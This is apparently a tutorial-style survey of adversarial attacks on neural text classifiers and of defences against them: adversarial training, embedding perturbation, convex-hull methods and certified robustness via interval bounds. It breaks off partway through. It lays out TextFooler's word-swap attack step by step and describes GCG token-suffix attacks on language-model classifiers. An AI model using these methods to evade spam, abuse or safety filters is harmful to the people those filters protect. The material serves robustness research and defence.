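# Adversarial training and certified robustness for text classifiers, compared with detecting or repairing attacked inputs

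## How are text classifiers attacked, and what kinds of defence exist?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed list of categories. Email providers use text classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, online forums use them to catch abuse, and film sites use them to sort reviews into positive and negative. Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on thousands of labelled texts. They are usually accurate on ordinary text, but an attacker can often make them produce a wrong label by changing a few words or letters. Researchers call an input an adversarial example if someone has changed it on purpose so that the classifier mislabels it, although a human would still give it the original label.

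Researchers have developed two kinds of defence. One makes the classifier itself robust, either by training it on worst-case inputs or by proving that no change of a stated kind can alter its prediction. The other leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a step that detects or repairs attacked inputs before they reach it.

### From words to a label

Before a neural network classifies a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, a 2018 language model that has been the usual test subject in this field, keeps most words whole and breaks rare ones into fragments, as Li, Ma and colleagues explain in *BERT-ATTACK* (2020). Because the network computes with numbers, it represents each token by a vector called an embedding. Tokens used in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings. The network combines the embeddings layer by layer, computes a score for each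 label, and outputs the label with the highest score. In notation, a classifier $f$ maps a text $x = (w_1, \dots, w_N)$ of $N$ words to a label $y$.

In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) give an example from a collection of film reviews: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Their classifier correctly labelled this sentence negative. When they replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", the label changed to positive, though no reader would take the new sentence for praise. "Engineered" has a different embedding from "contrived", and Jin and colleagues observe that a few keywords largely determine such predictions, so replacing a handful of them can be enough to change the label.

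### What the attacker may change

Calling a classifier robust means little without naming the attacks it resists. A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, how much, and what the attacker knows about the system.

In the synonym-substitution threat model, which most of the research uses, the attacker may replace any word with a member of that word's synonym set, $S(w_i)$. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, build the set from the $k$ nearest neighbours of the word in embedding space, within a fixed distance. The texts open to the attacker are then

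$$S_{adv}(x) = \{(w'_1, \dots, w'_N) : w'_i \in S(w_i) \cup \{w_i\}\}.$$

The number of words and their order stay fixed. Words that are close in embedding space don't always have similar meanings. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) point out in *TextBugger* that "better" is a close neighbour of "worst" in some embeddings, because the two words appear in similar sentences. Several attacks therefore take their synonyms from "counter-fitted" embeddings, which other researchers adjusted to push antonyms apart.

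An attacker can edit the characters within a word, turning "foolish" into "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh" or "fo0lish" (with a zero), and people will still read it correctly. A classifier with a fixed dictionary has no entry for the misspelling and substitutes a single "unknown" embedding, so the word's meaning is lost. A model that uses sub-word tokens instead splits the misspelling into fragments, which may carry little of the original meaning. A spelling checker can undo many of these edits, which is one reason synonym swaps have received more attention.

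Insertions and deletions, of letters or whole words, also change the length of the text, so positions in the old and new versions no longer line up. The natural measure here is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which insertions as crude as extra full stops and spaces lowered the toxicity scores from Perspective, Google's comment-rating service.

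Some attacks add text to the input and leave the original words intact. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, insert unrelated sentences at the start, middle or end of a text, and treat this as a separate threat from local edits. They study models that rank search results and chatbot answers, which are closely related to classifiers. A limit on edit distance that suits typing errors does not cover these attacks, because adding a ten-word sentence takes ten word insertions.

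Attackers can also rewrite whole sentences, which has mattered more since people began prompting large language models to act as classifiers. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) found that unguided small edits almost never fooled the 2024 models GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, but guided rewrites that kept the meaning often did.

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute directly which words matter most. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and see the output, usually a label with a confidence score. Some systems return only the label, which makes it much harder to find a successful attack. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, assume an attacker who sees only a yes-or-no decision and has ten tries per text.

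Results also depend on the limits placed on the attacker, and two papers that set them differently can report very different numbers for the same classifier. With no limits, some attacks will replace every word in a sentence. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) therefore sets four limits when comparing defences: a minimum similarity to the original text, at most 50 synonyms per word, a maximum share of words changed (10% for long film reviews, 30% for short news items), and a maximum number of queries equal to 50 times the number of words.

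### How a greedy attack finds the right words

TextFooler, the attack that produced the "contrived situations" example, is still a standard test in 2026. It needs only black-box access with confidence scores. Its search is greedy, meaning that it picks the best replacement for one word at a time and never revisits a choice. The attack runs as follows, where $F_Y(X)$ is the model's score for the correct label $Y$ on text $X$.

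1. Delete each word $w_i$ in turn and query the model on what remains, $X_{\setminus w_i}$. The importance of the word is the drop in the score for the correct label, $I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$. If the deletion alone flips the label, the rise in the new label's score counts as well.
2. Sort the words from most to least important, and drop function words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the most important word, collect up to 50 synonyms whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original. Keep those with the same part of speech.
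4. Put each candidate into the sentence and query the model again. Discard a candidate if a separate sentence-encoding model rates the new sentence as too different in meaning.
5. If any remaining candidate flips the label, choose the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the score for the correct label most, and return to step 3 with the next word on the list.

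If the list runs out before the label flips, the attack fails on that text. Jin and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier of IMDB film reviews, which average 215 words. The attack used an average of 1,134 queries per review and changed about 6% of the words, reducing accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking in the first step. On a set of single-sentence reviews, the full attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, while changing the same share of words, chosen at random, cut it only to 68.3%.

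Successful word swaps sometimes change a text's meaning, so not all of them are strictly adversarial examples. TextFooler, for instance, changed "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money". When Jin and colleagues had people label original and altered film reviews, the two sets of labels agreed 92% of the time. The check covered only 100 sentences with two judges, and some of the remaining 8% may be ordinary disagreement about ambiguous reviews. Still, raw attack success rates probably overstate classifiers' errors slightly.

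Three other attacks come up often:

- TextBugger tries four kinds of character edit and one near-synonym swap on each important word, and keeps whichever hurts the correct label most.
- BERT-Attack, by Li and colleagues, takes its replacements from BERT itself, which proposes words that fit the surrounding sentence.
- The genetic attack, from Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines and mutates the most promising ones.

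### Why nobody can check every variant

Testing a classifier on every permitted version of a review would show whether it is safe on that review, but there are usually too many versions to test. If 33 words in a review each have eight permitted synonyms, there are nine options for each of those words, and the review has $9^{33}$ versions, or more than $10^{31}$. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted the permitted versions of IMDB reviews under their synonym sets and found a median of $10^{31}$ and a maximum of $10^{271}$. A computer that classified a million versions per second would need around $3 \times 10^{17}$ years for the median review.

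Giving all synonyms the same embedding would avoid the search, since swapping them would make no difference, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues considered this approach and found that synonymy spreads along chains, from each word to its neighbours' neighbours. In their vocabulary of 50,000 words, a single group would have contained 19,122, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

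### What the accuracy figures measure

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after a particular attack. Inputs that the model misclassifies before the attack count as wrong in both. Some papers instead report the attack's success rate, often defined as the share of initially correct inputs that the attack causes the model to misclassify. By that definition, BERT's fall in accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% is a success rate of 85%.

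We want to know a model's robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs for which it is right on every permitted variant, and neither figure quite measures this. Nobody can enumerate the variants, so researchers bound robust accuracy from above and below.

An attack shows that an input is not robust by finding a variant that flips the label, but it can miss such variants because it does not try them all. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack will count many fragile inputs as safe. The overestimate can be especially large if the attack ignores the defence in place, so adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, are a fairer test.

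A certificate approaches it from below. It is a proof, for one particular input, that

$$f(x') = f(x) = y \quad \text{for all } x' \in S_{adv}(x).$$

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which such a proof of the correct answer exists. To avoid enumeration, the methods reason about a larger and simpler set that contains every permitted variant (interval bounds, for instance, enclose all the synonyms' embeddings in a box). If the model is right on the whole larger set, it is right on the variants. If it fails somewhere in the larger set, the failure may lie at a point that corresponds to no real text, so an input without a certificate may still be robust. Putting the two sides together:

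$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Jia and colleagues measured an undefended network's accuracy on IMDB reviews as 7.9% under the genetic attack and its certified accuracy as 0.1%, so its robust accuracy on those reviews lies between these two figures. Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy bound robust accuracy in this way only when both use the same threat model. For example, a certificate for eight synonyms per word gives no lower bound on a model's accuracy against TextFooler, which may choose among 50.

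### Four families of defence

Defences differ in which part of the system they change and in what comes out at the end.

| Family | What changes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The classifier's parameters | A label |
| Certification | How the answer is computed or checked, and usually the training too | A label, with a proof for the inputs where one succeeds |
| Detection | Nothing in the classifier; a separate check runs on the input | A flag, attacked or clean |
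| Restoration | The input text | A repaired text, which the classifier then labels |

Adversarial training means training a classifier on inputs or embeddings altered to maximise its loss, a measure of its error. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) distinguishes an explicit version, in which an attack such as TextFooler generates altered texts to add to the training data, from an implicit one, in which training shifts the embeddings directly without producing readable text. Both versions produce an ordinary classifier with different parameters. Neither guarantees robustness, so researchers have to attack the classifier to measure how robust it is.

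Certification guarantees that a classifier's answer will not change, but only for a specific input and the attacks covered by the stated threat model. Some methods report a certified radius, the largest number of changes to that input for which the answer provably stays the same.

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a detector as a function that returns 1 for an adversarial input and 0 for a clean one. A detector sits in front of the classifier, so an operator can add it to a model that somebody else trained. Someone must then decide how to handle flagged texts, for example by rejecting them or sending them to a human reviewer, and every false alarm affects a user who did nothing wrong. A flagged text also has no label, so accuracy under attack does not directly apply to a detector. The relevant measures are the share of attacks it catches and the share of clean texts it flags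 by mistake.

Restoration, also called purification, rewrites the input to remove a suspected attack before classification. The simplest example is a spelling corrector. Other methods mask some of the words and have a language model fill in the gaps. Because the process ends in a label, restoration can still be measured by its accuracy under attack, while clean accuracy shows how much the rewriting harms the classification of unattacked texts.

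Papers group these defences differently. Goyal and colleagues put identifying and correcting altered words in one category, which is reasonable because a system often has to locate a suspicious word before it can repair it. Bethany and colleagues list detection and purification separately. This separation helps when comparing defences, because a system that detects an attack can refuse to classify the input, while one that repairs the input still has to label it correctly.

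## How does adversarial training work when the input is text?

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's parameters, written $\theta$, to lower its average loss on the training texts. Adversarial training instead lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each text:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x' \in S_{adv}(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data $D$, $L$ is the loss, and $S_{adv}(x)$ is the set of variants of $x$ that the threat model permits. The inner maximisation is an attack that searches for the variant on which the current classifier does worst. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the variant the attack finds. The two steps alternate because each change to the parameters may create new weaknesses.

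With images, gradients make the inner step fairly easy. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest, and software can shift every pixel slightly in that direction. This doesn't work for words, because a gradient may show that moving the embedding of "good" slightly would raise the loss, but there is probably no word at the new position.

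The alternative is to search over actual words. There are too many combinations to try them all, and even a greedy attack is slow. At about 1,134 queries per IMDB review, TextFooler would need around 23 million queries to attack 20,000 training reviews once, and the attack has to be repeated as the classifier changes. Researchers have therefore made the word search faster, perturbed embeddings instead of words, or searched the space between the embeddings of a word's synonyms.

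### Adding attacked sentences to the training data

The oldest method is a form of data augmentation. A developer trains a classifier, attacks each training text once, gives the altered texts their original labels, and trains a new classifier on the old and new texts together. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, call this offline augmentation. The altered texts target the first classifier's mistakes, but the second classifier may make different ones. Online augmentation instead attacks the current version of the classifier throughout training, and newly attacked texts make up half of each training batch.

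Ivgi and Berant found that online augmentation gave substantially more robust models than offline augmentation on two film-review datasets and a question-answering dataset. They also tried adding four to eight copies of each text with randomly chosen synonyms, without any search. This did at least as well as offline augmentation and took about a tenth of the training time.

In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) found that augmenting the training data with random swaps left a classifier 46 points less accurate on IMDB under the genetic attack than their own defence did. The two findings are compatible because random variants can match a single round of out-of-date attacks but rarely include the hardest cases, which are a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

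Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, made online attacks affordable with a method called A2T, short for "Attacking to Training". Where TextFooler spends a separate query on ranking each word, A2T ranks them all from one forward and one backward pass through the network, using the size of the gradient at each word's embedding $\mathbf{e}_i$:

$$I(x_i) = \left\lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} L(\theta, x, y) \right\rVert_1$$

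A2T then replaces words greedily with neighbours that Yoo and Qi computed in advance from counter-fitted embeddings. DistilBERT, a small language model, checks that the meaning stays close to the original, and needs a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's sentence encoder. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took TextFooler 17,268 seconds. Changing only the ranking method cut this to 8,760 seconds, and the complete A2T attack took 5,988.

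Their training began with one ordinary pass through the data, followed by three adversarial passes. Before each adversarial pass, they attacked the current classifier until the number of successful examples reached 20% of the training set. They weighted the losses on clean and attacked texts equally. On IMDB, 20% produced a more robust classifier than the larger shares they tried.

A2T training cut the success rate of the A2T attack on a BERT classifier of IMDB reviews from 42.9% to 12.7%. It helped less consistently against other attacks. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 66.0% on IMDB, but only from 91.6% to 90.6% on a set of short film reviews, and it rose slightly on Yelp reviews. Testing a defence only against the attack used in its training can therefore make it look much more robust than it is.

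Testing the classifier on old examples, made to fool a different model, overstates its robustness even more. Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 texts with which TextFooler had fooled an ordinary BERT classifier of IMDB reviews, and the A2T-trained classifier labelled 94% of them correctly. But when TextFooler attacked the A2T-trained classifier directly, 66% of its attempts succeeded.

Augmentation can also teach the classifier mistakes, because an altered text keeps its original label even if its meaning has changed. Ivgi and Berant found that TextFooler allowed "compelling" to be replaced with "unconvincing" in a favourable review. They used a stricter filter to avoid training on such sentences with the wrong label. Yoo and Qi saw a related effect when they used replacement words predicted by BERT, which often fit the grammar but change the meaning. Clean accuracy on IMDB fell from 94.0% to 93.1%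 with these replacements but rose to 94.5% with synonyms.

Later attacks became fast enough to run on every training batch. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that can process many texts in parallel. It uses the gradient to choose the most influential word, takes likely replacements from BERT, and keeps the one that moves the vector for the whole text furthest in the direction that raises the loss. Meng and colleagues also used the attack to train BERT, without labels, to give a text and its attacked version similar vectors. Adding ordinary adversarial training afterwards produced more robust classifiers than adversarial training alone.

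### Perturbing embeddings by gradient steps

The search over words disappears if the attack operates on embeddings. Let $X$ be the embeddings of all the tokens in a text, and let $\delta$ be a set of small numbers to add to them. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(X+\delta), y)\right]$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the perturbation small, which is meant to preserve the text's meaning. The norm $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the size of the perturbation, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The permitted perturbations form a ball around the original embeddings.

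Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to search this ball. (Despite the name, the attack climbs, because it raises the loss.) Each step follows the rule

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t)\rVert}\right), \qquad g(\delta_t) = \nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(X+\delta_t), y)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ leaves $\delta$ alone if it is inside the ball. Otherwise it shrinks $\delta$ to length $\epsilon$ without changing its direction.

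In a small example, a one-word text has the two-number embedding $X = (1.0, 2.0)$, the step size is $\alpha = 0.5$ and the limit is $\epsilon = 0.8$. The current perturbation is $\delta_t = (0.5, 0.2)$, and the gradient there is $(3, 4)$.

1. The gradient has length $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, so dividing by 5 gives the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$.
2. Multiplying by the step size gives $(0.3, 0.4)$, and adding this to $\delta_t$ gives $(0.8, 0.6)$.
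3. The new perturbation has length $\sqrt{0.8^2+0.6^2} = 1.0$, which is over the limit. Multiplying by $0.8/1.0$ brings it back to $(0.64, 0.48)$.
4. The classifier now receives the embedding $(1.64, 2.48)$.

After $K$ such steps, training updates the parameters using the loss at the final point. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers per token, but the arithmetic is the same.

Each step requires a full pass forward and backward through the network, so PGD with ten steps makes training roughly ten times as expensive. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, reduced the waste. When software computes the gradient for the perturbation, it can obtain the gradient for the parameters at almost no extra cost. PGD discards the parameter gradients from the intermediate steps. FreeLB averages them and then makes one update:

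$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(X+\delta_t), y)$$

where $\tau$ is the learning rate. The classifier thus trains on all $K$ points along the path, from a random start to the strongest perturbation found. This amounts to a batch $K$ times larger, which explains the name: "free large-batch".

Fine-tuning often uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network in each pass. This means successive attack steps would target slightly different networks, so Zhu and colleagues kept the same parts switched off throughout each attack. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, this raised the score of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, from 69.3 to 71.1.

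Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, adapted the method to the fact that the same words recur across texts. FreeLB starts each perturbation at random. TAVAT stores the last perturbation found for each token in the vocabulary and starts from there the next time the token appears. It also gives each token its own limit, since some words matter more to the label than others. A token's perturbation is scaled by

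$$n^i = \frac{\lVert \eta^i \rVert}{\max_j \lVert \eta^j \rVert}$$

where $\eta^i$ is the perturbation of token $i$. If the perturbation of "dreadful" has length 0.4, the largest in the sentence, and that of "the" has length 0.1, their scaling factors are 1 and 0.25.

FreeLB and TAVAT were designed mainly to improve performance on ordinary text. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, FreeLB raised BERT's score from 78.3 to 79.4 and TAVAT raised it to 80.9. But when Li and colleagues compared defences under the same limits on the attacker, the two were almost equally robust to TextFooler.

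### Does it matter that no word has the perturbed embedding?

Meng and colleagues object that embedding-based training uses embeddings that may not match any word, while an attacker can only type words. The embedding $(1.64, 2.48)$ in the example above almost certainly matches no word. They add that much of the early work measured accuracy on ordinary benchmarks and never tested the classifiers against real word-swapping attacks.

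Zhu and colleagues answered the first point by describing their embedding adversary as "strictly stronger" than one limited to text, because it can change embeddings in ways that no choice of words could. A classifier that withstands every change to its embeddings must also withstand the few that correspond to words.

That argument works only if the ball is large enough to contain the synonyms. Suppose the nearest synonym of "awful" is at distance 1 in embedding space and the limit $\epsilon$ is 0.01. Every point the attack can try is then still far from the synonym. Dong and colleagues similarly argue that a ball of fixed radius often fails to match the arrangement of a word's substitutes.

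Li and colleagues found that enlarging the ball helped, as expected if it had been too small. They varied its size for both PGD and FreeLB, with BERT as the classifier, and measured accuracy on clean text and under two attacks.

| Method | Limit $\epsilon$ | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
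| PGD | None | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| FreeLB | None | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

With no limit on perturbation size, FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 30.5% to 45.8%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 95%. A limit of 1 gave the same results because the perturbations never grew that large. Each step has length at most $\alpha$, so $t$ steps can't produce a perturbation much longer than $t\alpha$, and the number of steps limits how far the search can go even without the projection.

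Li and colleagues called the version without a limit FreeLB++ and tested it with different numbers of steps. Clean accuracy was highest at five steps and accuracy under attack at about 30, and each fell with further steps. They suggest, but did not directly test, that a short search covers too little of the embedding space, while a very long one produces examples that no longer resemble the original text.

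FreeLB++ is decent evidence that training on perturbed embeddings can defend against real word swaps, even though most of those embeddings match no word. In the table, removing FreeLB's limit did not improve accuracy under BERT-Attack, which takes its replacements from a language model instead of a list of close neighbours. On IMDB, however, FreeLB++ also did much better than FreeLB under BERT-Attack, at 39.9% against 21.7%.

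### Searching the space between synonyms

Another response to the objection is to build the search region from the embeddings of a word and all its permitted synonyms. The region is the convex hull of these embeddings, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

Dong and colleagues argue that the hull is a better region than either a ball or a box. Suppose a word's embedding is at $(0,0)$ and its two synonyms are at $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$. The hull is a triangle with an area of 4. The smallest upright box containing the three points has an area of 9, and its far corner, $(3,3)$, is not a blend of the three words. A ball centred on the word needs a radius of $\sqrt{10}$ to reach the synonyms, so its area is about 31. The excess becomes far greater with hundreds of dimensions instead of two. A classifier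 that must resist attacks throughout a needlessly large region has less freedom to fit the data.

Searching a hull directly would be awkward, since each step might leave it and software would have to find the nearest point inside. Dong and colleagues avoid this in their method, ASCC (adversarial sparse convex combination), by searching over the weights. A point in the hull for word $x_i$ with $T$ permitted substitutes, including itself, is

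$$\hat{v}(x_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij}\, v(s_{ij}), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\hat{w}_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \exp(\hat{w}_{ik})}$$

where $v(s_{ij})$ is the embedding of substitute $j$. The numbers $\hat{w}_{ij}$ can take any value. The formula on the right, called a softmax, turns them into positive weights that add up to 1, so the result is always inside the hull and needs no projection.

In the example, setting all three numbers to 0 gives each word a weight of one third, which puts the point at the centre of the triangle, $(1.33, 1.33)$. Raising the number for the first synonym to 2 changes the weights to about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, which moves the point to $(2.47, 1.11)$, close to that synonym. The attack uses gradient steps to find the numbers that raise the loss most.

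A point in the middle of the hull is still not a word. ASCC therefore subtracts a penalty from the attack's objective, proportional to the entropy of the weights:

$$\mathcal{H}(w_i) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij} \log w_{ij}$$

Entropy is highest when the weights are equal and zero when one word has all the weight, so the penalty pushes the search towards real substitutions. Dong and colleagues tested its effect on an IMDB classifier built on a convolutional network, an older and simpler design than BERT. Without the penalty, accuracy was 75.1% under the genetic attack and 61.6% under PWWS, a greedy synonym attack. Setting the penalty's weight to 10 raised these to 78.2% and 75.7%, and clean accuracy rose as well. The large gain under PWWS supports the complaint about perturbations that match no word, since training improved when the worst cases looked more like words. At a weight of 15, accuracy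 under the genetic attack fell again because the search no longer found strong enough perturbations.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, had searched the hull differently a year earlier. Their method, DNE, blends each word with its synonyms, using weights first drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that sum to 1. One setting controls whether the blends fall near single words or near the average of them all. Gradient steps then adjust the weights to raise the loss, and the classifier trains on every point along the way. To classify a new text, DNE draws several random blends for each word and averages the predictions.

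DNE also trains on a hull larger than the one the attacker can use. If an attacker replaces "film" with "picture", the random blends at test time will mix "picture" with its own synonyms, some of which are not synonyms of "film". Zhou and colleagues therefore included synonyms of synonyms during training, with lower weights. The enlarged hull mattered more than any other part of the method. DNE's accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack was 75.4%, and it fell by 45 points without the enlarged hull, 34.6 without the gradient search, and 9.4 without the averaging at test time. The smallest hull is evidently not best for every defence, since the right region depends on what the classifier will receive in use.

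Hull methods also have an advantage in how they train the embeddings. In FreeLB, the perturbation is added separately to a word's embedding, so training adjusts only the embeddings of words in the text. A point in the hull is a blend of all the synonyms' embeddings, so each update adjusts all of them. To test whether this made the embeddings themselves more robust, Dong and colleagues froze the embeddings from an ASCC-trained model and trained a new classifier on them without any defence. Its accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for a classifier using standard embeddings.

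Unlike PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, both methods need a synonym list in advance, and they lose much of their advantage when the attacker uses a different list.

### Why clean accuracy can rise

In image recognition, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Zhu and colleagues cite drops of up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, two standard image collections. Text classifiers often become more accurate instead. For example, Li and colleagues found that FreeLB++ raised BERT's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 92.1% to 93.2%.

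Part of the reason may be that altered text resembles text people write. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (2022) makes this argument by comparing pixel noise with typing errors. An image with computed noise in every pixel is unlike the difficult images a camera produces, but people often make typos, so training a classifier on misspelt words better prepares it for ordinary messy text. The same reasoning applies to synonyms, since another reviewer might well have chosen the substitute word.

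This explanation suits A2T better than FreeLB, whose perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any real text. For FreeLB, a more likely explanation is regularisation, in which the perturbations discourage the classifier from relying on accidental details of its training data. Zhu and colleagues measured how much the loss could rise within a small region around each test input. On all three datasets they examined, the rise was smallest for models trained with FreeLB, and models with smaller rises tend to perform better on new data.

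If regularisation is the cause, small datasets should benefit most, because they are the easiest to overfit. The results partly support this. With RoBERTa, FreeLB added 3.6 points on a grammar test with 8,500 training examples but only 0.4 on an inference test with 393,000. With BERT, though, the score fell slightly on a paraphrase test with 3,700 examples.

The gain in clean accuracy also depends on the method and the strength of its perturbations. FreeLB++ reached its best clean accuracy at a much weaker setting than its best accuracy under attack, so maximizing robustness means giving up a little of the gain. A small perturbation that improves clean accuracy may also offer little protection. Hull methods can reduce clean accuracy much more. ASCC raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%.

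### Larger classifiers and longer attacks

Most of these experiments used BERT or smaller networks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied adversarial training on classifiers made from Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models, the largest of which were much larger than BERT. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and their tasks included detecting spam, classifying film reviews, and judging which of two chatbot answers was less harmful.

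The threat model also differed, in that the attacker could only add ten tokens to the end of the original text. The main attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses gradients to propose token replacements, tests them, and keeps the best one at each step. Howe and colleagues returned to adding attacked texts to the training data. In each training round, they attacked the current classifier, added 200 new attacked texts to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data.

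On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean text usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, although each example required more computation.

Training against GCG also protected the classifiers from BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its added text one token at a time. Protection was less reliable when the added tokens were placed elsewhere in the text. Large models kept most of their robustness when the tokens appeared nine tenths of the way through, while small ones improved slowly or not at all. No model was reliably protected when the tokens appeared at the beginning. The classifiers had apparently learned to resist strange tokens near the end of a text rather than anywhere in it.

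More training did not put the defender ahead either. Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needed to maintain a 2% success rate as the defender used more compute for training. For every model size, when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker needed to less than double its own. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and extrapolating this trend suggests it might disappear for large enough models. The balance could also shift if training used perturbations of a model's internal values, which take less compute to find than GCG's added tokens.

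### Why none of these methods gives a guarantee

Every method above replaces the inner maximisation with a search, which can miss the worst variant. Training lowers the loss on the variants the search finds, but the loss on others may stay high. Gradient steps in embedding space have the same problem because the loss has many peaks and the steps may climb a low one. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence from image models that PGD training with few steps can leave a loss surface so irregular that a stronger attack easily breaks the classifier.

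ASCC's search of the hull does not guarantee robustness. Every permitted substitution is a corner of the hull, so a proof that covered the whole hull would cover every substitution. But ASCC takes only ten gradient steps through the hull for each training text and tests only the points it visits. Even a perfect search would establish robustness only for the training texts, and a classifier in use receives new ones. Guaranteeing its answer on a new text requires an upper bound on the worst-case loss for that text, and an attack can supply only a lower bound.

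## How can interval bounds prove that no word substitution changes the answer?

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every number inside a network, and these limits hold for all permitted versions of a text at once. They also give an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If the correct label still scores highest at the least favourable limits, no permitted combination of word swaps can change the answer. Researchers first used the technique on image classifiers, and Jia and colleagues adapted it to word substitutions in 2019. The method computes the limits layer by layer, much as a network computes ordinary values, so certifying a review with $10^{31}$ versions takes only a few times as much work as classifying it once.

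### From a synonym set to a box

Suppose a word and its two permitted substitutes have the embeddings $(1.0, 0.2)$, $(0.8, 0.4)$ and $(0.9, 0.1)$. Whichever word the attacker chooses, the first coordinate is between 0.8 and 1.0 and the second is between 0.1 and 0.4. The box $[0.8, 1.0] \times [0.1, 0.4]$ therefore contains all three. In general, the limits for coordinate $j$ of word $i$ are

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(w_i) \cup \{w_i\}} v(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(w_i) \cup \{w_i\}} v(w)_j$$

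where $v(w)$ is the embedding of word $w$. Each word in the text gets its own box, so the calculation covers an attacker who changes every word at once. The same construction could cover misspellings, though a word has many more of those than synonyms.

Boxes also avoid merging words as different as "good" and "bad", which would happen if all synonyms shared a single embedding. Each box covers only one word's substitutes, and boxes can overlap without merging the words inside them.

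### Rules for each kind of layer

The next step is to compute bounds on each layer's output from the bounds on its input. Four rules cover most of the operations in a text classifier.

- **Linear layers** multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add the results. The output is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. Swapping the limits gives the smallest output.
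- **ReLU** replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output never falls as its input rises, so it can be applied to each limit separately. The interval $[-0.5, 2]$ becomes $[0, 2]$.
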